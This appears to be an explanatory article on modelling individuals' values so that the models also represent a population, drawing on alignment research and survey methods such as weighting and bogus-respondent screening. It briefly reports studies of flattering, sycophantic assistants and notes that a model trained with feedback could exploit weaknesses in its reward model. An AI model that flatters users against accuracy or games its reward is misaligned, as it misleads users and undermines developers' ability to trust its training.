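# Building AI models of individual people's values that also represent a population

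## What it means to capture a person's values in a model

A personal value model is an AI model, a prompt or a set of parameters used to predict what one person would value, choose or answer. Researchers build these models from questionnaires, ratings of chatbot replies and other records of what people say and do. Some researchers want an assistant that suits its user. Others want to model many people, chosen so that the models together represent a town, a country or some other population. The work belongs partly to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and partly to survey research.

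Alignment researchers have mostly left the word "values" undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. All 94 papers cite at least one of four founding works, three of which are on learning from human feedback, so the figures apply better to that tradition than to newer work on individuals.

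### Values, attitudes, preferences and choices

Suppose Marta values honesty but dislikes blunt replies. She shows a chatbot a letter she has written, gets two comments on it, and picks the flattering one over the harsh one. Honesty is one of her values, her dislike of bluntness is an attitude, her liking the flattering comment more is a preference, and picking it is a choice. She can make that choice without being confused or insincere about valuing honesty.

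*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. People also rank their values, and the ranking largely determines what they do, because nearly any act serves some values at the expense of others. Marta's honesty competes with her kindness, and perhaps with her wish to think well of her own writing.

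An attitude is narrower than a value. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) adopts the usual definition of an attitude as a tendency to view a particular thing with favour or disfavour, which a person may remember or form on the spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. A choice is an act that somebody else can observe. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states altogether, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely not followed him.

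A person's values are worth distinguishing from her preferences because people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In their account, a person evaluates the options under several concepts (is this comment honest? is it kind?), weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. A record of the decision reveals little about how she weighed them. Marta might have made the same click because she cares nothing for honesty or because she cares a great deal but was tired that evening. A model trained on her clicks may predict the next click well and still fail on a new kind of case, where the same values carry different weight.

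*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how common Marta's pattern is. In an international survey it cites, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI. The paper's own experiments randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of one assistant that differed only in their instructions. When a user pushed wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet participants rated the accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the plain one. They did not rate the openly flattering versions higher than the plain one either. Because the survey and the experiments had different participants, the results don't show that any one person wanted honesty and then rated it lower.

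Having people choose directly shows more clearly how they differ. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants each talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering assistant. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely than those who picked the flattering one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. People weigh flattery against objectivity differently, and a personal value model has to capture how each person does so.

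### How a language model learns from human judgements

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. It writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. Training on a large body of text gives it fluency and factual knowledge, but its replies may still be unhelpful or unsafe. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train the model to imitate good replies that people wrote. Next, they ask people which of two replies to the same request is better, and train a reward model on these comparisons to score any reply. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because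 it could exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

One comparison in their survey comes from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements of chatbot replies. One model's reply to a question about the president of South Africa was "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

To get from such verdicts to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

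P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two replies, or how good each is by the person's own standards, and b measures how closely her choices follow those utilities. At b = 0 she picks each reply half the time, whatever the utilities. As b grows, she comes closer to picking the better reply every time. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, she picks A 55% of the time when b is 0.2, 73% when b is 1, and 95% when b is 3.

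Only the product of b and the gap in utility affects the probabilities in this formula, so doubling b and halving every utility leaves them unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a person with mild preferences who answers carefully from a person with strong preferences who answers carelessly. No amount of further data of the same kind would resolve this identifiability problem. Liu and colleagues write the formula without b, which amounts to setting b to 1 and rescaling the utilities to match. This is harmless when ranking replies for one person, but it can cause problems when adding up the utilities of several people.

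The usual procedure also pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward. Suppose 100 people compare a frank reply A with a gentle reply B, and 60 would always choose A while 40 would always choose B. With b at 1, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The fit would be the same if all 100 people slightly preferred A and each chose it six times in ten. The single reward therefore represents the 40 people's firm preference for B as noise in a shared preference for A.

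Machine learning has traditionally treated disagreement this way, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues note in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). The pooled score is also not a neutral "human preference". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it reflects a rule for combining people's preferences that nobody chose and that results from the sampling scheme and the fitting method. The alternative is to let utilities differ between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each type of person a separate set of weights over shared features of the request and the reply. The model can then distinguish the 60 from the 40, provided that each person has supplied enough judgements.

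### From pluralism to the individual

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build language models that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a "Silicon Valley default". In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate its several aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model might describe the range of positions people hold. It might argue faithfully from one stated position, such as giving priority to residents with limited mobility. Or it might reproduce the distribution of views in a population, such as 50% for broad expansion, 30% for expansion with exemptions and 20% for no change.

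Taken to its limit, pluralism means one model per person. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, call this individualistic alignment, a "maximal version of pluralistic alignment". They argue that sorting people by age, income or nationality hides the differences within each group. They turned people's answers to the World Values Survey into plain statements, gave a language model up to 200 statements from one person, and had it pick that person's statements on other questions. On the simpler version of the task, with two sides to each question, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was right 63.5% of the time. Assigning everybody the most popular answer was right 65% of the time. A respectable score evidently requires very little knowledge of the person, although a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained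 on other respondents' answers reached 74.7%.

Wu and Bodhwani treat modelling the individual as a problem related to pluralism rather than another level of it. They reason that a system can be accurate about one user without covering a population, and that a well-calibrated population estimate does not guarantee a suitable reply for any particular user. They are right about the evidence. Anyone who wants personal models to represent a population has to prove separately that the models are accurate about individuals and that they cover the population.

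### Three uses, three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and researchers should define it before collecting data. For a model of a person's values, the estimand depends on how the model will be used.

One use of a model of someone's values is to adapt an assistant to them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use a 57-item questionnaire to score each user on 19 values. For every request, they multiply each value's importance to the user, relative to her own average, by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1), and steer the reply towards the two values with the highest products. They estimate how closely the priorities expressed in a reply match those in the user's profile, and state that they are not trying to predict users' choices. A system could match Marta's profile perfectly and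 still be wrong about everything she clicks on.

A model has to capture more if it will be used to act on someone's behalf. If software is to answer Marta's letters or negotiate her lease, the estimand might be what she would decide in a new situation or what she would approve of after reflection. These differ whenever she would regret her own decision, so the builder has to choose one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that either version of her preferences should govern a general assistant, because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They would hold the assistant to the standards of a good assistant. Even if they are right, it would still need to know a good deal about Marta, but it would use a model of her as evidence rather than as orders.

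The remaining use is to estimate what a population values, where Marta's answer matters only as part of the estimate. A researcher might want to know the share of adults in her country who, this month, would choose the frank comment over the gentle one. Sorensen and colleagues point out that averaging over models of individuals gives the population's distribution of answers. That average can still be accurate when the model of Marta makes mistakes that would be unacceptable in software that signs her lease.

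### Two kinds of error

An error about the person is a wrong prediction for her by the model. Researchers make an error about the population when they model the wrong people or combine their answers incorrectly.

In a hypothetical population of ten people, five want frank comments and five want gentle ones. One team models all ten and gets four wrong, two from each group. The errors cancel out, so its estimate of the share who want frankness is exactly right at 50%. Another team models five volunteers and gets all of them right, but four of the five happen to want frankness, so its estimate is 80%.

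A line of algebra covers both cases. Let y be 1 for a person who wants frankness and 0 for one who does not, let ŷ be the model's prediction for her, let w be her weight in the estimate (the weights add up to 1), and let Y be the true share in the population. Then

Σwŷ − Y = Σw(ŷ − y) + (Σwy − Y)

The first sum on the right collects the errors in the models of individual people, where errors in opposite directions offset each other. The bracketed term is the error in representing the population, which would remain even if every model were perfect. For the first team, the bracketed term was zero and the individual errors cancelled, but such cancelling isn't guaranteed. If the models tend to overstate everyone's fondness for gentleness, the errors share a sign and carry into the estimate in full, however good the sample is.

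A model's errors about different groups can also cancel out in the overall figure. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally sized groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. Its overall figure of 0.5 is exactly right, but its figure for each group is off by 0.6.

### Validity, reliability and representativeness

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the estimand. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. For people, the usual check is test–retest reliability, which is how closely they reproduce their own answers when asked again later. Representativeness is the degree to which the people in the study, after any weighting, match the population on the quantity of interest. Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample fits known population totals.

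If Marta picks the flattering comment every time, her clicks are highly reliable but still a poor measure of how much she values honesty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ratings of AI replies. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will answer consistently, and they will disagree without necessarily holding different values. Other raters have no settled view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

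Removing inconsistent raters reduces errors about individuals, but if those raters also tend to hold different views from the rest, it makes the data less representative of the population. How consistently people answer also limits how accurate any personal model can be, including a digital twin, which is a language model that answers as one real person would. The model cannot be expected to match answers that the person does not give again when asked the same question.

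### The order of the steps

Researchers first define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, because it determines what counts as an error. They then choose whom to study, since no later calculation can recover the views of people who had no chance of taking part and differ from those who did. Next they decide what to ask, knowing that answers shift with the wording, what behaviour to record alongside the answers, and how many judgements each person must give. After collecting this material, they build a model of each person, either as a description in words that a language model reads or as a reward function fitted to that person. They test each model against answers that the person gave and the model has not seen, and only then combine the models into a population estimate. The test has to come first because the total can look right even when many of the individual models are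 wrong, as it would have for the team that was wrong about four people in ten.

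## Choosing whom to ask

Before asking people what they value, a research team has to decide whose values the answers will represent. For a chatbot, the usual choices are its users, the adults of one country, or everyone it affects.

Users have a good claim to be asked because the replies affect them directly. They are also easy to sample, since the company can draw names at random from its list of accounts. But users already like the product enough to use it, and it affects other people too. If Marta has a chatbot write to her landlord, the landlord has a stake in how honest the letter is. A country's adults are the natural choice when the results will inform a law or a public standard. Governments also publish the number of adults by age, sex and level of education, which researchers need to correct a lopsided sample.

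"Everyone affected" has the strongest moral claim and is the hardest group to study, because nobody has a list of its members or can say exactly who belongs to it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, treat participation as a matter of justice and want input from local people who know what their communities need. They also point out that irreconcilable preferences matter more when developers align a model with a group, a culture or humanity than when they align it with one person.

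For population estimates, a country's adults are usually the most practical group to interview, with extra interviews in any small group that the product affects heavily. In a September 2025 survey, for example, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed more Asian Americans than their share of the population to describe them more precisely, then gave each of their responses less weight in the national figures.

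### Coverage, selection, nonresponse and false answers

Coverage error arises when some members of the population have no chance of taking part. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win every state but two. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, trace the mistake to the magazine's pool of respondents, mostly car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers. Online surveys have a gap of their own. More than 10% of Americans did not use the internet when Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) wrote *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*

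Selection error arises when the people who take part differ from those who could have but didn't. Wang and colleagues polled users of the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of their sample but 47% of the electorate.

Nonresponse error can arise when people selected for a survey ignore the letter or decline to take part. Wang and colleagues note that, by one measure, response rates in American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. A low rate distorts the results only when the people who don't respond would, on the whole, have answered differently from those who do.

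False respondents are people who answer without regard to the truth, usually to collect a reward. They need separate treatment because they corrupt the answers themselves.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put coverage, selection and nonresponse into a single formula:

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × s

The error is the average answer among those who responded minus the average in the whole population. Here f is the share of the population that responded, s is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they spread, and r is the correlation across the whole population between responding and the answer. If people who would say yes are more likely to respond, r is positive and the sample overstates yes. The formula assumes nothing about how the sample came about, because it only rewrites the error in other terms. It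 does require true answers, so it doesn't cover false respondents.

Suppose one million people out of 250 million volunteer to say whether they prefer frank comments to gentle ones, and the population splits evenly. Then f is 0.004, the square root is about 15.8, and s is 0.5. If r is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation, the error is 0.005 × 15.8 × 0.5, or 3.9 percentage points. The usual formula for a random sample of one million gives a margin of error of 0.1 points.

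Even such a small correlation affects who volunteers. Of every 100,000 people who like frankness, 432 volunteer, compared with 368 of every 100,000 who like gentleness. Hardly anybody would notice that difference, but it means that 54% of the volunteers like frankness.

Meng also works out how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well on average:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × r²)

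For the million volunteers, this comes to about 160 people. Doubling the number of volunteers raises it to roughly 320, while halving r raises it to about 640. The size of the population also matters. With the same r, a million volunteers from a country of ten million would be as informative as about 4,400 random respondents. Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps r close to zero, at around one divided by the square root of the population. For 250 million people that is 0.00006, about an eightieth of the r in the example.

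Nobody can estimate r from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample responded. Meng could calculate it for the 2016 US presidential election because officials had counted the votes. In a large election survey, r for intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. There is no official count of how many adults prefer frank comments. A team studying values can include some questions with known answers, such as whether people voted, and calculate r for those. The result would be only a rough guide to r for questions about values, since people who are keen to answer surveys may differ from other people in whether they vote but not in how much they like frankness, or the reverse.

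Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, applied the formula to three surveys that asked Americans about COVID-19 vaccination, which the government also counted. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 its estimate was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by the polling firm Ipsos for the news outlet Axios had about 1,000 responses a wave and was off by 4.2 points at its worst. In April 2021, a week of Facebook responses carried less information than a random sample of ten people. For India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reports an average error of 37% in a survey of about 25,000 people and 14% in one of about 2,700.

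### Probability samples and opt-in panels

The Axios-Ipsos panel did well mainly because of how Ipsos recruited it. Ipsos drew addresses at random from the postal service's list, wrote to them, and gave a tablet and an internet connection to people who had neither. A sample is a probability sample if every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered through advertisements, reward websites or a sign-up page, and nobody knows their chances of selection.

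Pew's American Trends Panel is an example of a good current probability panel. Pew draws households from a postal address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. In the September 2025 survey, 8,750 of the 9,928 panel members Pew approached responded, a rate of 88%. That rate excludes people who never joined the panel or who later left it. Only 12% of the people Pew first approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by September 2025. Multiplying these three rates by the 88% gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

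Pew's sample loses 97 people in 100, and Pew knows each household's chance of getting a letter but not each person's chance of replying, so it is arguably no longer a probability sample. The best evidence that the method still works comes from Mercer and Lau (2023), *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. In the summer of 2021, they put the same questions to nearly 30,000 people across three probability panels and three opt-in samples, and weighted all six in the same way. On 28 facts known from government sources, the probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in errors were far larger for adults under 30 (11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8), compared with 3.6 points for both groups in the probability panels.

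All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, although the weighting took account of volunteering and voter registration. People who agree to join a panel are more civic-minded than average, so a sample of them may well overstate how much the public cares about duty or community.

### Bogus respondents

Much of the error in the opt-in samples in Mercer and Lau's comparison appeared to come from people who said yes to nearly everything. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing such respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults that Pew ran in November 2024.

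One method was to ask about things that almost nobody has done. Pew asked respondents whether they used Fizzypress, a social network it had invented, and whether they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, served on a rare type of icebreaker, or visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had been to the station. Mercer counted anyone who said yes to any of the four questions as bogus. Another method was a commercial screening service, which asks people a few questions before the survey and checks their devices for signs of fraud. For the last method, Pew asked for names and addresses and kept only the people it could find in a national file of registered voters.

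| | No screening | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a senseless or otherwise problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average pull of the answer shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Trump | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

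Matching to the voter file made the data worse on two of the three quality measures. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and those people were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. The trap questions did about as well as the screening service and discarded far fewer people. They reduced habitual yes-saying, as expected, because they are designed to catch people who do it. They also reduced the tendency to choose the first answer, which is stronger evidence that they work because it is a different kind of carelessness.

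All three methods made the election estimate worse. Harris received 48% of the vote and Trump 50%, so the tie in the unscreened sample was close to the result. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, and the two errors had nearly cancelled out. Mercer suspects that bogus respondents name whoever won. In earlier opt-in samples, people who said yes to everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points.

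For someone building personal value models, a bogus respondent is worse than a missing one, because the resulting model represents no real person. It can still look reliable, since a respondent who always says yes is easy to predict. Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, so models of those groups would be distorted most. Pollsters who recruit offline at random largely avoid this problem, because nobody can sign up for their surveys repeatedly. Pew used GPT-4o to sort most of the written answers, and classed only about 1% of all the answers as probably written by AI. However, those answers had a distinctive style, so subtler ones may have gone unnoticed, and the survey dates from 2024.

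### Weighting and raking

After removing false respondents, researchers use weighting to correct the mix of people who remain. If women are 50% of the population but 40% of the sample, each woman counts as 50/40, or 1.25 people, and each man as 50/60, or about 0.83.

Raking extends this to several traits when researchers know the population total for each trait but not for every combination. For example, a sample of 100 people might have 40 male graduates, 20 male non-graduates, 20 female graduates and 20 female non-graduates, while the population is half male and 30% graduate. Correcting for sex gives men and women a total weight of 50 each, but graduates still make up 58%. Correcting for education then lowers graduates to 30%, but it also lowers men to 45%. The researchers repeat the two corrections in turn until both totals fit the population. After two rounds, men are at 49.9%, a woman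 without a degree counts for about 1.9 people, and a man with a degree counts for a little under half a person.

Uneven weights can increase error. In Meng's version of the formula for weighted samples, (1 − f) under the square root becomes (1 − f + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Weighting therefore helps only if it shrinks r by more than it increases the square root. Pew limits this increase by trimming the most extreme 1% of weights at each end.

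Weighting also depends on two assumptions, which *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) sets out formally. Everyone in the population must have some chance of taking part. Among people with the same measured traits, whether someone takes part must be unrelated to how they would answer.

With opt-in samples, the second assumption often fails. Mercer and colleagues tried raking and more elaborate methods on over 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016, and compared the results with 24 facts from government surveys. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting, and the best method removed about 30% of it. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the demographic ones cut the error by a further 1.4 points. Replacing raking with a more complex method never reduced it by more than 0.3 points, and raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people reduced it by 0.2. The choice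 of traits mattered more than the choice of method, but its effect varied by subject. The political traits helped greatly on questions about political engagement and slightly increased the error on personal finance.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters who want estimates for small groups, or who have a very lopsided sample, often use multilevel regression with poststratification. Wang and colleagues gave it an extreme test with an Xbox poll of 345,858 people, nearly two thirds of them under 30. Without adjustment, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

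The researchers began by dividing the electorate into cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. That made 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell, far too few to average. So they fitted a regression in which each trait adds something to or subtracts something from a person's probability of supporting Barack Obama. The regression is multilevel because it treats the effects of, say, the 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) as draws from one bell curve, whose width the data determine. A state with few respondents then gets an estimate close to that of the average state, and one with many keeps its own. Next, the researchers used the regression to predict support in every cell, including the empty ones. The last step, poststratification, averages the predictions according to the number of voters in each cell:

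population estimate = Σ(N × ŷ) / ΣN

Here N is the number of voters in a cell and ŷ is the predicted support there. On the day before the election, the estimate was 0.6 points from the result.

This success may not carry over to other questions, because the cells included party and previous vote, which predict the next vote extremely well. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists strong predictors of the outcome among the method's requirements. Wang and colleagues had to take their cell sizes from exit polls, because the government survey that researchers commonly use does not record party. Censuses rarely record the best predictors of opinion, as Marbach (2026) notes in *Bounding MrP*, and privacy rules often keep governments from publishing how the traits they do record combine. When combinations are missing, Marbach calculates the highest and lowest estimates that fit the published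 totals and reports that range instead of a single guess. It isn't clear what trait would predict a preference between frank and gentle comments as well as party predicts votes.

### What no weighting can repair

Suppose half of a population enjoys talking to chatbots, and 70% of those people prefer gentle comments. In the other half, 40% prefer them, so the figure for the whole population is 55%. If the enthusiasts are twice as likely to volunteer for a study of chatbots, they make up two thirds of the volunteers, and the study finds 60%. If this pattern is the same across ages, sexes and education levels, weighting on those traits will leave the estimate at 60%, and multilevel regression will estimate 60% in every demographic group.

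This happened in the Household Pulse survey. After weighting, its sample matched the population on education and race almost exactly, but the survey still overstated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Something the weights didn't capture made vaccinated people more likely to respond.

Researchers need to know both how much their volunteers like chatbots and how common that enthusiasm is in the population. The population figure has to come from a probability sample. Pew runs a separate reference survey to get such figures for internet use, religion and party affiliation. A team studying values could buy a few questions on someone else's probability panel for the same purpose. This would probably reduce its error more than recruiting thousands of extra volunteers.

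### How PRISM chose its raters

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset because most collections of human feedback on AI came from small or unusual groups and recorded little about who answered. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Most then held about six conversations with chatbots, some on any subject they chose, some on their values and some on controversial topics. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

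Kirk and colleagues matched their samples from the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. They call these samples census-representative, but the participants were volunteers from an opt-in pool. Matching on these three traits, like weighting on them, assumes that the volunteers' values are typical of people of the same age, ethnicity and gender.

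PRISM's most useful experiment tests whether it matters who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of raters from the matched samples, let each group pick the model with the highest average rating, and asked how well that model would suit other people. The groups were either random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller groups more often picked a model that suited the population worse. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited outsiders less well. In the US sample, models picked by 100 white raters suited the population as a whole better than those picked by 100 representative raters, but suited people who weren't white less well.

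The ranking of models also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is noise, since random groups of 100 disagreed widely about the ten best models, and some may reflect what people chose to talk about. The models are out of date, but the method would work on any others. Even the most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of its contests, though it usually had three rivals and would have won about 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

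### Community Alignment

Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta, has more people and more data on each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and a survey with a separate sample. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, though Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative. The survey covered 15,000 people in the same five countries, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited to match each country by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race.

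Better recruitment cannot fix a lack of variety in the replies that people choose among. In the survey, participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason, and people within every country differed widely. The 21 AI models that the researchers tested did not differ widely. Their English replies were almost all secular and centred on self-expression, a combination that fitted only 41% of the participants. When a model produced four replies in the ordinary way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional reply, or none that put security first. A devout rater who has to choose among four secular replies will be recorded as preferring a secular one.

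Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model for four replies "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether developers could train a model towards a given value, using an AI judge in place of human raters. Training barely changed the model when the judge chose among PRISM's original replies, but when it chose among the diverse replies, the trained model beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same standard in both cases, so the difference came from the replies it had to choose from. Community Alignment used the diverse-reply method for three of the four replies that opened each conversation.

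### More people or more from each person

A budget for judgements can go towards more people or more judgements per person, and the best split depends on what the researchers want to estimate. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and the median Community Alignment annotator made 67. The older HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people.

For a random sample of n people who each make m judgements, the standard error of the population average is

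√((B + W/m)/n)

where B is the variance between people and W is the variance of one person's judgements around her own average. Suppose a team can afford 60,000 judgements, and people's chances of choosing the frank comment average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, so that B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. With 3,000 people making 20 judgements each, the population figure has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the figure for any one person has a standard error of about 9 points. With 600 people making 100 judgements each, the numbers are 1.2 and 4. Breadth serves the population estimate and depth serves the personal models, which need repeated comparisons from each person in any case.

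Both population figures are much smaller than the 3.9 points of error that an r of 0.005 produced among the million volunteers. A team that can only reach volunteers gains little from recruiting more of them in the same way, and would do better to spend the money on reaching different people or learning more about each one. Asking each person for more judgements can also skew the sample, because people willing to make 100 may be more patient, or more in need of the payment, than people who stop after five.

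One way to model individuals in detail and also represent a population is to give a short questionnaire about values to a large probability sample, then invite a random subset to the long sessions. Researchers can use the questionnaire answers to check whether the people who finish the sessions differ from those who refuse or drop out. They can also weight the personal models by people's stated values, which no census records.

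## Asking people about their values

A questionnaire for a large sample has to be short, and a usable one can take less than five minutes. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four inventories that Schwartz designed, which take between two and twenty minutes. All four measure ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite values conflict. For example, a person who wants novelty and excitement often has to give up some safety and order.

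In the oldest inventory, respondents rate 57 abstract terms such as "equality" from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). People with little schooling find this hard. The Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes people, and respondents say how similar each one is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait, for conformity, reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits. The newest version has 57 portraits and divides the ten values into 19. For studies with little room, *The Development and Validation of Brief and Ultrabrief Measures of Values* (Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, 2016) shortens a 40-portrait version to 20 items and to 10.

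These inventories are broad and may miss the distinction a particular study needs. Schwartz counts honesty as part of benevolence, along with helpfulness and loyalty. So if Marta scores high on benevolence, she might want the frank comment on her letter because it is honest, or the gentle one because it is kind. A team interested in frankness would have to write its own items.

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people in dozens of countries how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in their lives. They also show a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home, such as independence and obedience, and ask people to choose up to five. The limit is useful because, without one, people call most good things important. In the survey's sixth wave, 88% of respondents described friends as very or rather important, according to IHSN's data catalogue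 entry *Important in life* (2021).

### Interviews, including those by AI

In an open interview, people answer in their own words and the interviewer follows up. This used to be too expensive for large samples, but language models can now do the interviewing. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 70 languages. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people began with productivity at work, then said when asked more that they really wanted more time with their families. A questionnaire that stopped at the first answer would have recorded a different value. However, the participants were all active users, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive.

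Only a small experiment directly compares AI interviewers with human ones. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, rated on a five-point scale, but with so few people it could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point. The human interviewers were trained but not experts. The AI was a small model that malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day.

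Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, show that interviews can bring out considerations that questionnaire scores don't capture. In late 2025 they had an AI interview Germans about migration, then gave the same people standard survey questions. Supporters of the SPD and FDP parties had fairly similar average scores on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration (5.2 and about 6.5). But social cohesion took up 19% of what the SPD supporters said and 9% of what the FDP supporters said. Knowing which considerations a person raises can help a model of their values handle new kinds of cases.

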